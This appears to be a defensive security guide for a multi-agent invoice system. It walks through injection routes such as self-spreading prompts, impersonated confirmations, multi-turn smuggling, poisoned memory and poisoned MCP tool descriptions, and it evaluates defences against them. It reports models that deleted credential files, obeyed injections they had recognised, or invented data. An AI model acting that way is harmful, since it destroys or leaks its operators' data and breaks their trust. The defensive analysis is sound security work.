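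The invoice system avoids those two attacks because it has five fixed agents and does not choose among unknown agents' cards. It is more exposed to a false confirmation. For example, an attachment might include a line, formatted like an internal note, saying that the records agent has already checked the account number. If the mail agent copies that line into its summary, the coordinator receives a genuine message from the mail agent containing what looks like the records agent's confirmation, and may skip the check.

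### Self-copying prompts

An injected instruction can include a command to copy the full injected text into the agent's output. If the agent obeys, the next agent receives the whole text, so the attack does not depend on a summary keeping the important part. This works only if agents can write free-form text and read each other's output.

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed that self-copying prompts can spread between agents. According to Triedman and colleagues' summary, these prompts led systems running GPT-4o to steal data, write scams or malware, or manipulate content over 80 per cent of the time. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so the figure may not apply to current models.

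In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL tested self-spreading prompts, which they called "mind viruses", on newer models than earlier studies had used, according to the Russian security magazine Xakep's *Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться между ИИ-агентами* (2026). They ran laboratory tests on a simulation of six agents writing software together and on a chain of agents modelled on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. Each agent ran in its own restricted environment but kept two files between sessions, and the harness added their contents to the agent's standing instructions. One of these files, SOUL.md, accounted for 88 per cent of the attempts to pass a prompt on, and 55 per cent of those attempts infected the next agent.

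Some of the prompts were meant to spread a belief, and four contained instructions to do something specific, such as advertise a cryptocurrency or delete files. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 deleted a directory of passwords, access keys and project files after the prompt led it to believe it was tidying up a shared computer.

The more capable models were not reliably safer. In the software simulation, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash adopted a prompt about the superiority of AI, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 ignored it. In the chain, however, GPT-5.4 was as vulnerable as Haiku 4.5, while Sonnet 4.6 found the instruction in its own file, deleted it and warned the agent it was working with. A company therefore can't assume that a model that resists an attack in one system will resist it in another. Agents with an empty SOUL.md were the most susceptible to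 the prompts, and agents with a specific job and a queue of tasks spread them less.

The researchers also passed each of the four practical prompts along a chain of twenty agents, deleting everything except SOUL.md at each step. All four reached the end, and some changed along the way and became more infectious. If each step had independently had a 55 per cent chance of success, a prompt would have reached the end about six times in a million. Some prompts must therefore copy themselves far more reliably than the average suggests, at least in a set-up like this one, so a reviewer can't show that a long path is safe by multiplying the average rate for one step along it.

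The best defence the researchers found was to add a paragraph to the agent's standing instructions warning it about such prompts. This almost stopped the spread. They then spent fifteen rounds improving their prompts against Haiku 4.5, but none of more than 150 variants infected more than one agent in the chain. This persistent attack covered only one model, and Kimi K2.5 wrote nearly all the prompts, so a stronger attacker might do better.

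An infection grows when each infected agent infects more than one other on average. At an infection rate of 55 per cent per recipient, an agent that writes to one other would infect 0.55 agents on average, while a coordinator that writes to four would infect 2.2. The invoice system's coordinator is therefore the worst place for a self-copying prompt to arrive. With only five agents, the prompt would soon stop spreading inside the company, but it could stay in an agent's memory after the task ended. It could also leave through the report agent, which e-mails auditors and board members, some of whom may have agents that read their mail.

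### Steering over several turns

A hostile agent can adjust its attack after each reply from the agent it is targeting, whereas a hostile document gets one chance to mislead the agent that reads it. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this kind of adaptive attack agent session smuggling when it happens over A2A. The attacker must control an agent that the victim's agent already deals with, and the victim's agent must keep earlier exchanges from the session in its context.

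The hostile agent first behaves normally and answers the questions put to it. Over several exchanges it builds false trust and slips its own instructions into the conversation. *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Underhill, 2025) describes the injection as covert because the person who started the task may see only the final answer. Unit 42 presents a technique but no success rate, and it says the research reveals no flaw in A2A itself. Any protocol that keeps a record of recent exchanges would have the same problem. MCP has since dropped its sessions, but the risk remains because an agent's own context can still hold the earlier conversation.

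The invoice system currently gives an outsider little room to build an attack over several messages, because the mail agent can read e-mail but cannot send any. A supplier's agent could write ten times without getting a reply to learn from. That would change if the company let the mail agent ask suppliers about missing order numbers, which somebody might reasonably request. A hostile agent could then ask which orders were open, correct a delivery date, and several messages later mention a new bank account as if both sides had already agreed to it. A filter that examined one message at a time could reasonably pass all of them.

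### Shared files and memory

One agent can affect another without sending it a message. For example, a records agent might save an account number from a stranger's e-mail, and a payments agent that later reads the entry may be unable to tell where the number came from. The attacker needs a place where one agent writes and another reads, and a reading agent that assumes the contents are true.

Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee Security, found this weakness in coding agents he tested in their vendors' own code repositories, according to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026). OpenAI's Codex CLI could run a job in several stages that shared a working folder, and a later stage would treat what an earlier one had written there as trusted context. In Anthropic's pipeline, one step approved a command because it looked safe and another published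 the output by default, and together they leaked secrets. Anthropic fixed each fault he reported, but he kept finding new attack routes, including one that needed no outbound connection to the attacker. Meged attributes the vulnerability to how the harness decides what to trust, and regards prompt injection as only the means of delivery.

The Anthropic and EPFL experiments suggest that where the harness puts a file's contents matters a great deal. Prompts in ordinary working files infected the next agent about 17 per cent of the time, far less often than prompts in SOUL.md, which the harness loads into the standing instructions. The prompts may have differed between the two groups, but the gap is large enough to act on. In the invoice system, the payments agent should receive the account number as a value in a fixed field. It doesn't need the free-text notes beside the number, some of which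 came from suppliers, and the harness should never add those notes to the agent's standing instructions.

False information in shared memory can come from an agent's mistake as well as from an attacker. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which several language model agents work together on open-ended goals, agents searched for days for a contact list that one of them had invented. Agents in the invoice system could likewise waste time searching for a purchase order that never existed, or pay an invoice against it.

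### Errors without an attacker

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues studied ordinary failures by collecting records of multi-agent systems at work. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that their taxonomy, MAST, covers 1,642 traces from seven frameworks and has 14 types of failure. A language model labelled the traces. The types fall into three groups: faults in system design, misalignment between agents, and failures to check the finished work.

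*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) attributes 32.3 per cent of failures to misalignment between agents, the group that concerns coordination. This breakdown probably repeats Cemri and colleagues' count, so it should not be treated as independent confirmation. Within the group, agents drifted from the task (7.4 per cent of all failures), went ahead without asking about something unclear (6.8), restarted the conversation (2.2), ignored another agent's input (1.9) or withheld information (0.8). The remaining type, in which an agent's action does not match its reasoning, accounts for about 13 per cent by subtraction. All these figures are shares of failures, so they do not measure how often a system fails.

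Suppose the invoice system handles two suppliers with nearly the same name, and the mail agent leaves out the registration number that tells them apart. If the records agent picks one without asking, the money can go to the wrong company even if every later step is correct.

Later agents do not necessarily catch an earlier agent's mistake. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline that produced a confident probability because its later stages never checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance. In another case, agents criticised each other's answers until a correct minority view disappeared. These are single cases, but they are a reason to ask what a proposed checking agent would check. For example, an agent that reads only the coordinator's summary cannot notice a missing registration number.

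Better models should remove some of these errors. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found consistently fewer failures with Gemini 3 Flash than with the other models it compared. But Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), argue that better models alone will not be enough, because even an organisation of capable people can fail badly if its structure is flawed. The example of the two suppliers supports their argument, because no model can use a number that another agent left out, though a better one might stop and ask for it.

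MAST is also limited when outside agents take part, because it came from systems whose agents shared a coordinator and a workspace, as *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out. The invoice system works this way today. If suppliers' agents joined, each would hold private information and serve its own employer, so an agent could fail the manufacturing company by doing exactly what its owner wanted.

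### Telling an attack from an error

Logs often show that something went wrong without showing why. *LumiMAS* (2025), a study of monitoring for multi-agent systems, matched several attacks to failure types in the MAST taxonomy. One of these failures, drifting from the task, could result from direct injection, indirect injection, poisoned memory or a model's hallucination. The finance department therefore could not tell from an alert for task drift whether the cause was an attack or a software fault.

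It is also hard to know how many false alarms a sign would cause. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers its taxonomy as a basis for early detection, but by design it covers only multi-round runs that ended in a wrong answer. A company will have to check its own records to learn how often the same patterns appear in runs that go well. The table gives a likely sign of each mechanism in the invoice system and an innocent event that could look the same.

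| Mechanism | What the combined logs might show | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Relayed instruction | The records agent changes a bank account during a task that began with an invoice, and nobody in finance asked for the change | The supplier has changed banks |
| Impersonation | The coordinator acts on a confirmation from the records agent, but the records agent sent none during that task | The confirmation belongs to an earlier task |
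| Self-copying prompt | Nearly the same passage appears in the output or memory of several agents soon after one of them read it | The passage is a standard footer on the supplier's e-mails |
| Steering over several turns | A conversation about an order moves gradually towards bank details or payment limits | A real dispute has become more complicated |
| Shared files and memory | The payments agent uses a value that another agent saved in a different task, after reading outside text | The records agent was updating supplier data as usual |
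| Error without an attacker | Two agents record different amounts or suppliers for the same invoice | A credit note arrived between the two readings |

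## Protecting messages between agents

For every channel on the map, the reviewers need to determine separately who sent each message, whether anyone altered it on the way, and whether its content is safe to act on. Cryptographic checks can establish the first two, but they cannot distinguish a sensible request from a harmful one.

Teams should treat who sent a message, whether it was changed in transit, and whether the recipient should act on it as separate questions. In the example of the false notice about a supplier's bank details, the mail agent did send the summary and nobody changed it in transit, but the coordinator would still be wrong to act on it. If a design document calls that channel "secure", the reviewers should ask which question the designers meant.

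### Signatures and replay

The simplest way for an agent to identify itself is to send a secret, such as an access token, with each request. The receiver then knows that the sender had the token, but not who the sender was. Anyone who copies the token can use it to send their own messages.

A digital signature ties the sender's identity to one message. The sending agent's harness holds a private key and uses it to calculate a short value from the exact bytes of the message. The receiving harness checks that value with a matching public key, which cannot produce signatures. If somebody changes an amount from €1,900 to €9,100 in transit, the check fails. The private key should never enter the model's context, where an injected instruction could get the model to reveal it.

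A signature no longer matches a message once another agent rewords it. When the coordinator turns the mail agent's summary into a payment request, it has to sign the new text itself, so the payments agent can verify only that the coordinator wrote the request. The coordinator can attach the original signed message so that software can compare the two. This is easy if both messages have an amount field, but comparing prose takes another model, which an attacker could also mislead.

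An attacker who cannot forge a signature may still be able to record a valid message and send it again, which is called a replay. To prevent this, the sending harness signs a unique message number, an expiry time, the task and the intended recipient along with the message. The receiving harness stores each number until the message expires and rejects repeats. Naming the recipient stops an attacker from redirecting a message meant for the records agent to the payments agent. The company should also reject a second payment for the same supplier and invoice number, because a legitimate agent may repeat a request when a network reply is lost.

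How much signing helps depends on where the agents run. If all five agents run inside one program, an attacker who breaks into it gets all five keys, so signatures add little protection. Signatures are more useful when messages wait in a queue that other software can write to, or when messages are sent to another company.

### What A2A and MCP require

An early version of the A2A Protocol specification required a server to authenticate every incoming request using credentials that the client sent in the headers. The client had to obtain those credentials outside the protocol. A token in a header identifies the client but does not protect the message body against alteration; the encrypted connection provides that protection.

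Version 1.0 of the A2A protocol added a way to verify signatures on agent cards and to declare that a connection needs mutual TLS, according to Agentic Portal's *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*. TLS is the encryption that web browsers use, and mutual TLS requires both sides to present certificates. Card signatures and security schemes are optional fields, according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, so a client that wants signed cards has to refuse unsigned ones. A valid signature on a card also doesn't protect later messages. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that who published a card is only one of several identity questions. Reviewers should also check the version header, because the Agentic AI Foundation warns that a request without one counts as version 0.3.

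The Model Context Protocol project says the July 2026 version of MCP brought authorization closer to OAuth and OpenID Connect, two common standards for granting access and proving identity. These rules help a server decide whether a client may call it, but the client still needs another way to judge whether the text it gets back is safe. A team using either standard may still be open to replay, and can check by capturing a harmless request and sending it twice.

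Zheng and Zhang (2026) examined the specifications more systematically in *AgentRFC*. They assume an attacker who controls the network and can intercept, change, replay and insert messages, a standard assumption in the study of cryptographic protocols. Their attacker can also do three things specific to agents: plant instructions in a tool's output, forge or exaggerate what a tool or agent card offers, and pass on more authority than an agent received. This attacker is much stronger than the stranger with an e-mail account, who controls no part of the network. The assumption suits a channel to another company's agents better than a channel inside one server.

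Zheng and Zhang turned the written rules of five protocols into formal models. A program then checked every state that a system of two or three agents could reach against 11 security principles. It found 33 violations across the 55 combinations of protocol and principle.

Those violations differ in kind. The MCP specification required servers to sanitise tool outputs, but Zheng and Zhang found that the reference software did no sanitising. The A2A specification did not address limits on delegation, user consent or audit records, so a violation there means that the protocol leaves the work to whoever builds the system. A company can use the A2A violations as a list of controls it has to supply itself. The MCP requirement is hard to meet in full, because software can strip hidden characters from a text but cannot reliably detect sentences that would mislead a model.

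They also modelled pairs of protocols joined by a bridge, such as a program that feeds MCP tool results into A2A delegations. Of 21 security properties, 20 failed. The protocols specify no security for bridges, so these results show which failures the standards permit, not how often real bridges fail.

*AgentRFC*'s findings are preliminary. People had to interpret the specifications, and the models describe versions older than MCP's July release. The introduction reports 42 tests on working software that confirmed violations, but the discussion describes such testing as ongoing and withholds the details until vendors have had time to respond. *AgentRFC* is therefore more useful as a checklist than as an assessment of a current product.

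### Structured handoffs

A structured handoff limits what an agent can send, even if someone has misled it. In the invoice system, the mail agent may pass on only four fields, and software rejects anything else before it reaches the coordinator's model.

| Field | What the software accepts |
|---|---|
| Supplier number | Six digits that match a supplier in the database |
| Invoice number | Up to 20 letters, digits and hyphens |
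| Amount | A positive number with two decimal places, below a set ceiling |
| Date | A real date within the past year |

The message can no longer carry the notice about new bank details, because it has no field for it. A supplier who really has changed banks must deal with a person in finance. The limits on the invoice number matter because a field that accepted any text would let instructions back in. Even 20 characters can spell a short command, so the harness should treat the number as a value to look up and keep it out of the models' contexts where it can.

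Developers can enforce rules about message format with ordinary tools. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP's July version standardised the descriptions of tools' inputs and outputs on JSON Schema 2020-12, a language for defining typed fields. Some systems also prevent the model from generating text that doesn't fit the format. Both methods guarantee the format of an answer but don't check whether it is true.

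A misled mail agent can still report €91,000 for an invoice of €19,000. To catch this, a program finds the supplier's open purchase orders and compares the amount with what the company ordered and received. If no order matches, or more than one does, the program sends the invoice to a person. The order data must come from the company's own records, and the same e-mail must not be able to make the records agent change them. Otherwise the attacker could supply both figures. An attacker with access to a supplier's mailbox may know the size of a real order and send a false invoice that passes this check, but the payment would still go to the account on file.

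This control leaves out information that the payments agent needs. The company built the agent to handle part-deliveries, credit notes and disputed sums, none of which fit the four fields. The company could send those cases to a person or add a field with four permitted values: full delivery, part-delivery, credit note and dispute. The new field would carry two bits of information, which is too little to hold an instruction, though a misled agent could still choose the wrong value.

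Counting bits measures how much an attacker can communicate, but it is a poor guide to the damage they can do. For example, an amount in cents up to €1 million has 100 million possible values, or about 27 bits. An attacker who controls that amount can't use it to give orders, but can still cause a loss of €1 million.

### How a label follows the data

Structured handoffs work when the developers know in advance which facts an agent needs. For less predictable work, software can attach a provenance label to each piece of data and check the labels before an agent acts. This is information flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s. The procedure has three steps:

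1. **Label the data when it arrives.** The tool that reads the mailbox marks an e-mail as untrusted. The tool that reads purchase orders marks them as trusted.
2. **Carry the labels forward.** If a model reads an untrusted e-mail and a trusted order, the software marks its answer as untrusted, because it cannot tell which of them influenced the answer.
3. **Check the labels before each tool call.** A policy engine, which is software outside the model, refuses a payment if untrusted text could have influenced the decision to make it.

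A second set of labels protects confidential data by listing who may read it. Suppose finance and purchasing may read the contract prices, while finance and the auditors may read the monthly accounts. Only finance may read a report that draws on both, so the policy engine stops the report agent from sending it to the auditors.

Used alone, these rules soon bring an agent to a halt, because once it has read one e-mail, everything it decides for the rest of the task counts as untrusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIDES, a Microsoft design that deals with this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. The planner receives only a name for the text, such as "email 1". It can pass that name to a tool, or have a separate model with no tools read the e-mail and answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no.

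In the invoice system, the planner could ask the separate model for the amount and then request a payment without seeing the e-mail. The decision to pay would count as trusted, but the amount would still be labelled untrusted. A policy based only on the decision to pay would let a false amount through. The company could instead set a policy that blocks the payment until the purchase-order check confirms the amount. Changing a label from untrusted to trusted after such a check is called endorsement.

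CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) fixes the plan before the planning model sees any untrusted data. The model writes the steps as a short program, and an e-mail can supply values to that program but cannot add a step. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains that FIDES is more flexible because its planner can open a hidden text if it needs to, although doing so restricts what it can do afterwards. CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that Python's features make it difficult to prove in advance where data will flow.

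Each time one agent passes a message to another, the message's trust label has to go with it. The harness should write the label, because a misled model could mark its own output as trusted, and the signature should cover both the label and the message. Stored data needs labels too, so the supplier database should keep one beside each account number for the policy engine to check before a payment.

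Labels also don't stop some attacks. An e-mail could persuade the separate model to write a misleading summary without changing which tools the planner calls. Costa and colleagues assume that tools and their descriptions are trustworthy, so their guarantee doesn't cover poisoned tool descriptions. It also doesn't cover mistakes a model makes without being attacked.

### What labels cost in completed tasks

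Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. Against an unprotected agent running GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. None succeeded against FIDES with its label checks on, but 21 did with the checks off, because nothing stopped the planner from opening a hidden text and acting on it.

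The perfect score calls for some caution because the researchers marked as untrusted every type of field that the benchmark uses for an attack, so no attack could arrive in mislabelled data. A company labelling its own data won't have that advantage. The test also covered only one agent with tools, so it does not show whether independently built agents would keep the labels when they pass data to each other.

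Protection was expensive. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the GPT-4o agents completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Type of task | No protection | Simple agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic planner under the same checks. However, the unweighted average completion rate across the four task groups was 84 per cent for the unprotected agent and 50 per cent for FIDES, a larger loss than the "up to 30 %" that Kolluri and colleagues later gave for such defences. Using o1, a stronger reasoning model, narrowed the gap and raised FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks from 41 to 68 per cent.

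Some of the failures were intended, because many banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the checks exist to prevent. Paying an invoice is similar because the agent has to act on a document from outside. If a company added labels without a trusted check, such as the purchase-order comparison, its payments agent would probably make very few payments.

The software can ask a person for approval instead of abandoning a blocked task. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this is the fairer test, because many agents already ask for approval before every consequential action. They built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the policies and tries to avoid breaking them. With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1 per cent of AgentDojo tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1 per cent for FIDES and 24.3 per cent for an agent that needed approval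 for every consequential action.

With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA reduced the total number of approvals on successfully completed tasks from 36.8 to 19.2, averaged over five runs. Its completion rate was slightly lower in this comparison, at 73.2 per cent against 75.7, although Kolluri and colleagues describe it as equal or better.

PRUDENTIA saves some approvals by asking a person to endorse a whole text, so one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals for an e-mail that lists ten jobs. This seems unwise for invoices, because one careless click would also make the system trust any instruction hidden in the e-mail. The experiments assumed that people would recognise and stop an attack, so they did not measure this risk. Finance staff should approve each payment and its supplier separately, with the source of each figure in view.

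### Labels in products

By late 2026, developers could use information flow control in real products, but mostly as an experimental option. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that reads a public bug report containing a hidden request for a secret file. FIDES lets the agent open the file but labels the contents private, then blocks the agent from posting a public comment.

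By default, the framework treats unlabelled tool output as trusted and public. In the invoice system, a developer who forgot to label one mailbox tool would undo the protection without seeing an error. The reviewers should ask for a list of unlabelled tools, and the company should set its own rule that unlabelled output is untrusted.

Microsoft and GitHub have also added labels to GitHub's MCP server, which gives agents access to code and bug reports. According to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, developers have to request the labels in the server's configuration. GitHub's command-line coding assistant can enforce policies based on the labels if the user turns on an experimental feature, but the feature does not yet cover every tool or other MCP servers.

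The labels travel in the metadata of MCP messages. Older clients ignore them and keep working, but the labels offer no protection unless the client enforces them. Microsoft plans to work with the MCP community on a proposal to add labels and policies to the protocol. Until the community adopts this or a similar proposal, a company that connects products from several vendors will need to test whether labels pass between them, or run a gateway that adds the labels.

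### Four defences in a six-agent system

The tests of FIDES and PRUDENTIA used single agents. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested defences on a six-agent system that analysed financial documents. It had a coordinator and agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all old by 2026, and reported the highest success rate among the three models for each attack.

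The researchers defined 14 attack routes and wrote 50 attack texts for each, revising those that failed to overcome the agents' standing instructions. An attack succeeded if it got an agent to act outside its permitted role, which four of the six agents did at least once. Indirect injection through tool output had the highest success rate of any category, at 43 per cent, and poisoned documents had the highest of any single route, at 48 per cent.

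Paul and Nandy then tried four defences, separately and together:

- **Signed messages** carry a record of the agent that wrote them, the task and earlier contributors. Receivers set unsigned messages aside.
- **Boundary filters** check the format and length of everything that enters or leaves an agent, and use a small trained model to look for instructions.
- **Limited tool access** gives each agent only the tools its role needs.
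- **Anomaly detection** looks for unusual patterns of communication.

The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded under each arrangement.

| Attack category | Routes | Standing instructions only | Signing added | Filters added | Limited tools added | Anomaly detection added | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, through user input | 3 | 19 | 19 | 8.4 | 19 | 14 | 3.8 |
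| Indirect, through tool output | 4 | 43 | 43 | 9.5 | 34 | 38 | 4.6 |
| Between agents | 4 | 31 | 2.8 | 31 | 31 | 24 | 1.2 |
| Cascading, through the coordinator | 3 | 28 | 18 | 22 | 16 | 4.5 | 3.4 |

Paul and Nandy report an overall fall from 31.2 to 4.2 per cent. The starting figure matches the average of the category rates, weighted by number of routes, but the same calculation for the final figure gives (3 × 3.8 + 4 × 4.6 + 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 3.4) / 14 = 3.2 per cent. The error makes the defences look slightly worse than the category rates do, so it doesn't suggest exaggeration, but nobody seems to have checked the headline number carefully.

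The result for signing is harder to accept. Paul and Nandy attribute the fall from 31 to 2.8 per cent to the fact that injected instructions cannot forge a signature, but response poisoning does not require forgery. In that attack, a compromised agent puts the instructions in its own message, which its harness would sign like any other. Signing would stop an outsider from inserting false messages into the channel, so the result might make sense if the test delivered attacks that way. The record of earlier contributors could also help if receivers rejected messages with an untrusted source, but Paul and Nandy describe no such rule.

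Even on Paul and Nandy's own account, 2.8 per cent is too low. They say signing prevents attacks through three of the four routes between agents. The fourth route uses very long messages to push the receiver's standing instructions out of its context, and it succeeded 28 per cent of the time before the defences. If signing stopped the first three completely and had no effect on the fourth, the average success rate would be 28 / 4 = 7 per cent.

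The filters inspected every message between agents and limited its length, yet the success rate of attacks between agents stayed at exactly 31 per cent. This is equally odd, because a length limit should have had some effect on attacks that depend on long messages.

The filters also wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of legitimate content. If that rate applies independently to each of the 15 messages in Paul and Nandy's example workflow, about 30 per cent of legitimate workflows would trigger at least one false alarm (1 − 0.977¹⁵ ≈ 0.29). The delay is less of a concern, since signing and filtering together added 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second workflow.

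Paul and Nandy also fixed the 50 texts for each route in advance, so the attackers could not respond to the defences. They acknowledge that an attacker who adapted might do better. Their study supports using several kinds of control, because no single defence did well in every category. It does not give the invoice company reason to expect that only 4 per cent of attacks would succeed against its own system, or that signing would stop a misled mail agent.

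### Which control answers which question

For each channel, the reviewers can use the table to see which questions the existing controls leave open.

| Control | Who sent it? | Did anyone alter it? | Is it safe to act on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access token | Identifies whoever holds the token, including a thief | No help | No help |
| Mutual TLS | Identifies the two ends of one connection | Protects the message between those ends | No help |
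| Signed message | Identifies the holder of the key | Detects any change | No help: a misled agent's message also gets a valid signature |
| Signed message number, recipient and expiry time | Ties the message to one recipient and occasion | Detects repeated or redirected messages | No help |
| Signed agent card | Identifies who vouches for the card | Detects changes to the card only | No help |
| Structured handoff | No help | No help | Keeps out free-text instructions but lets false values through |
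| Check against the purchase order | No help | May catch a changed amount | Catches amounts that match no order |
| Boundary filter | No help | No help | Catches some hostile text and blocks some honest messages |
| Provenance label with a policy engine | Records where the data came from, if the label is correct | Needs a signature to protect the label | Blocks actions that untrusted text could have influenced |

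## Choosing tools and limiting what they can do

Controls on messages limit what an attacker can tell an agent, but a misled agent can still do whatever its tools allow. For each tool, the company has to decide whether to trust it, which agent needs it, how narrow to make it, where to enforce its limits and which uses need a person's approval. Making the decisions in this order saves work, because the company doesn't have to write limits for tools it has rejected.

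### How a tool's description reaches the model

When an agent connects to an MCP server, the harness requests a list of the server's tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary prose and a schema for the arguments. The harness normally copies all of this into the model's context so that the model can use the tools. Whoever writes a description can therefore add instructions to the context before any user makes a request. Security researchers call this tool poisoning.

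The attack can work even if the model never calls the poisoned tool. Suppose the company connects its payments agent to a stranger's currency converter, and the converter's description falsely states that all payments must go through a certain clearing account. When the agent next pays a genuine invoice, it might put that account number into a call to the company's own payment tool. The log would show a call to a legitimate tool and none to the converter.

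*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,348 test cases of this kind, built around 45 real MCP servers. The descriptions that worked had three parts: a condition for acting, the action itself and a plausible reason for it. When the researchers reused text from other injection tests, which contained only the action, almost none of the attacks succeeded. Reviewers should therefore look closely at any sentence in a tool's description about when or how to use a different tool.

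A malicious server can also give its tool the same name as a legitimate one. *MCPGuard* (2025) describes how the client may then call the wrong tool, because the name doesn't show which server the tool belongs to. Software can prevent this by refusing duplicate names.

### How often poisoned descriptions work

Wang and colleagues' attacks succeeded 36.5 per cent of the time on average across 20 models from 2024 and 2025. The highest rate was 72.8 per cent, for o1-mini. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models, some of them much newer, for *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026). They ran 45 attacks on each model through eleven agent frameworks and a plain connection with no framework, and 22.9 per cent of the valid attempts succeeded.

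The model made far more difference than the framework. Claude Fable 5 followed the attacker in 0.4 per cent of attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 in 1.5 per cent and Amazon Nova Pro in 49.7 per cent. Nine of the twelve set-ups, including the one without a framework, had rates between 23.4 and 26.1 per cent. None of the frameworks checked tool descriptions for instructions or compared them with earlier versions. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6 per cent, only because it rejects duplicate tool names.

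The overall success rate measures how often the model obeyed the attacker more than how often secrets were stolen. The planted secret reached the researchers' server in only 12.1 per cent of the successes. In about half of the successes, the model called a tool on the attacker's own server, which only recorded the call, though a real attacker's server could have used whatever it received.

Models also sometimes complied with attacks they had recognized. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the tool call the attacker wanted.

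Scanning descriptions for suspicious patterns helps somewhat. One scanner rejected 20 of the 45 attacks, but also 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Human reviewers may also miss attacks in languages they don't read. Chinese or German text that presented the theft as a compliance step succeeded 66 per cent of the time.

### What researchers have found in public servers

Poisoned descriptions seem to be much rarer in practice than in research papers. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry and scanned the code of 14,353. The scanner found no poisoned descriptions, but it recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 code repositories, and pattern matching would miss disguised instructions. An earlier survey of four other registries, *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), flagged 18 servers for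 suspicious tool text, though some of the developers had apparently just mentioned other tools without realising the risk.

Ordinary carelessness was much more common. After correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimates that 6.8 per cent of the scanned servers were exposed to the network without proper authentication. A server's popularity on GitHub was almost no indication of its safety.

The best-known real attack used a change in the code rather than a poisoned description. The package postmark-mcp posed as an official tool of the e-mail service Postmark on npm, a public library of JavaScript software. Postmark says the publisher built trust over 15 versions, then added a back door in version 1.0.16 that secretly sent a blind copy of users' e-mails to an outside server. SC Media reports that Koi Security, which discovered the attack, called the package the first malicious MCP server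 seen in the real world.

It is unclear how many people used the package. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* gives 1,500 downloads a week, while Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* gives 1,643 in total. Both figures could be right if the package was available for little more than a week.

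If the invoice system's report agent had used this package, the attacker would have received a copy of every report. The agent's calls would still have named only the correct recipients, so neither the tool's description nor the agent's log would have revealed the theft.

### Keeping approval up to date

*MCP-38* lists several ways a tool can change after approval: its description or code may be altered, a software library it uses may be compromised, or its server address may lead to a different machine. A tool may also change through small steps that each seem harmless. The paper reported that, as of March 2026, MCP clients did not alert users when a tool's definition changed.

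Kraishan found that 51.1 per cent of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version had changed their description, packages or address. At least half of those first changed on the day they were published. The 370 servers (4.2 per cent) that had moved to a different host under the same name matter more for security. Most of these moves were probably routine, but the registry gives clients no way to tell a routine move from a takeover. It also keeps no history of tool definitions, so it cannot show whether the text that reaches the model has changed.

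The company can deal with most of this through three rules:

- **Use only tools on a reviewed list.** Each entry records the publisher, version, server address, full description and the person who approved it. The reviewer confirms the publisher on the vendor's own website. This check would have exposed postmark-mcp, because Postmark had never published an MCP server on npm.
- **Fix the version.** The harness installs one exact version and checks its digest, a short value calculated from the files that changes if anyone alters them. A company that had fixed postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 would not have received the back door automatically.
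- **Renew approval after any change.** The harness compares the tool's current definition and address with the approved ones and blocks the tool if they differ.

The harness can also replace the publisher's description with one the company wrote. This removes poisoned descriptions without relying on a scanner, but the tool's results can still contain hostile text.

Fixed versions work less well for a tool that runs on somebody else's server, because its owner can change the code without changing anything the company can see. *ProbeID* (2026) tests a partial remedy: the client sends trial calls and compares the answers with those it recorded when the tool was approved. In a simulated swap across 16 tasks, this reduced corrupted calls from 6.3 to 1.7 per cent. The company would be safer running its own copy of any tool that handles payments or confidential data.

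The company also needs to recheck tools that have never changed. In an 89-day study, *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) found that teams that use a tool's change history to decide whether to recheck it will miss some new changes. It recommends tying approval to the exact content that was reviewed and periodically checking the whole list of tools.

### Deciding which agent needs the tool

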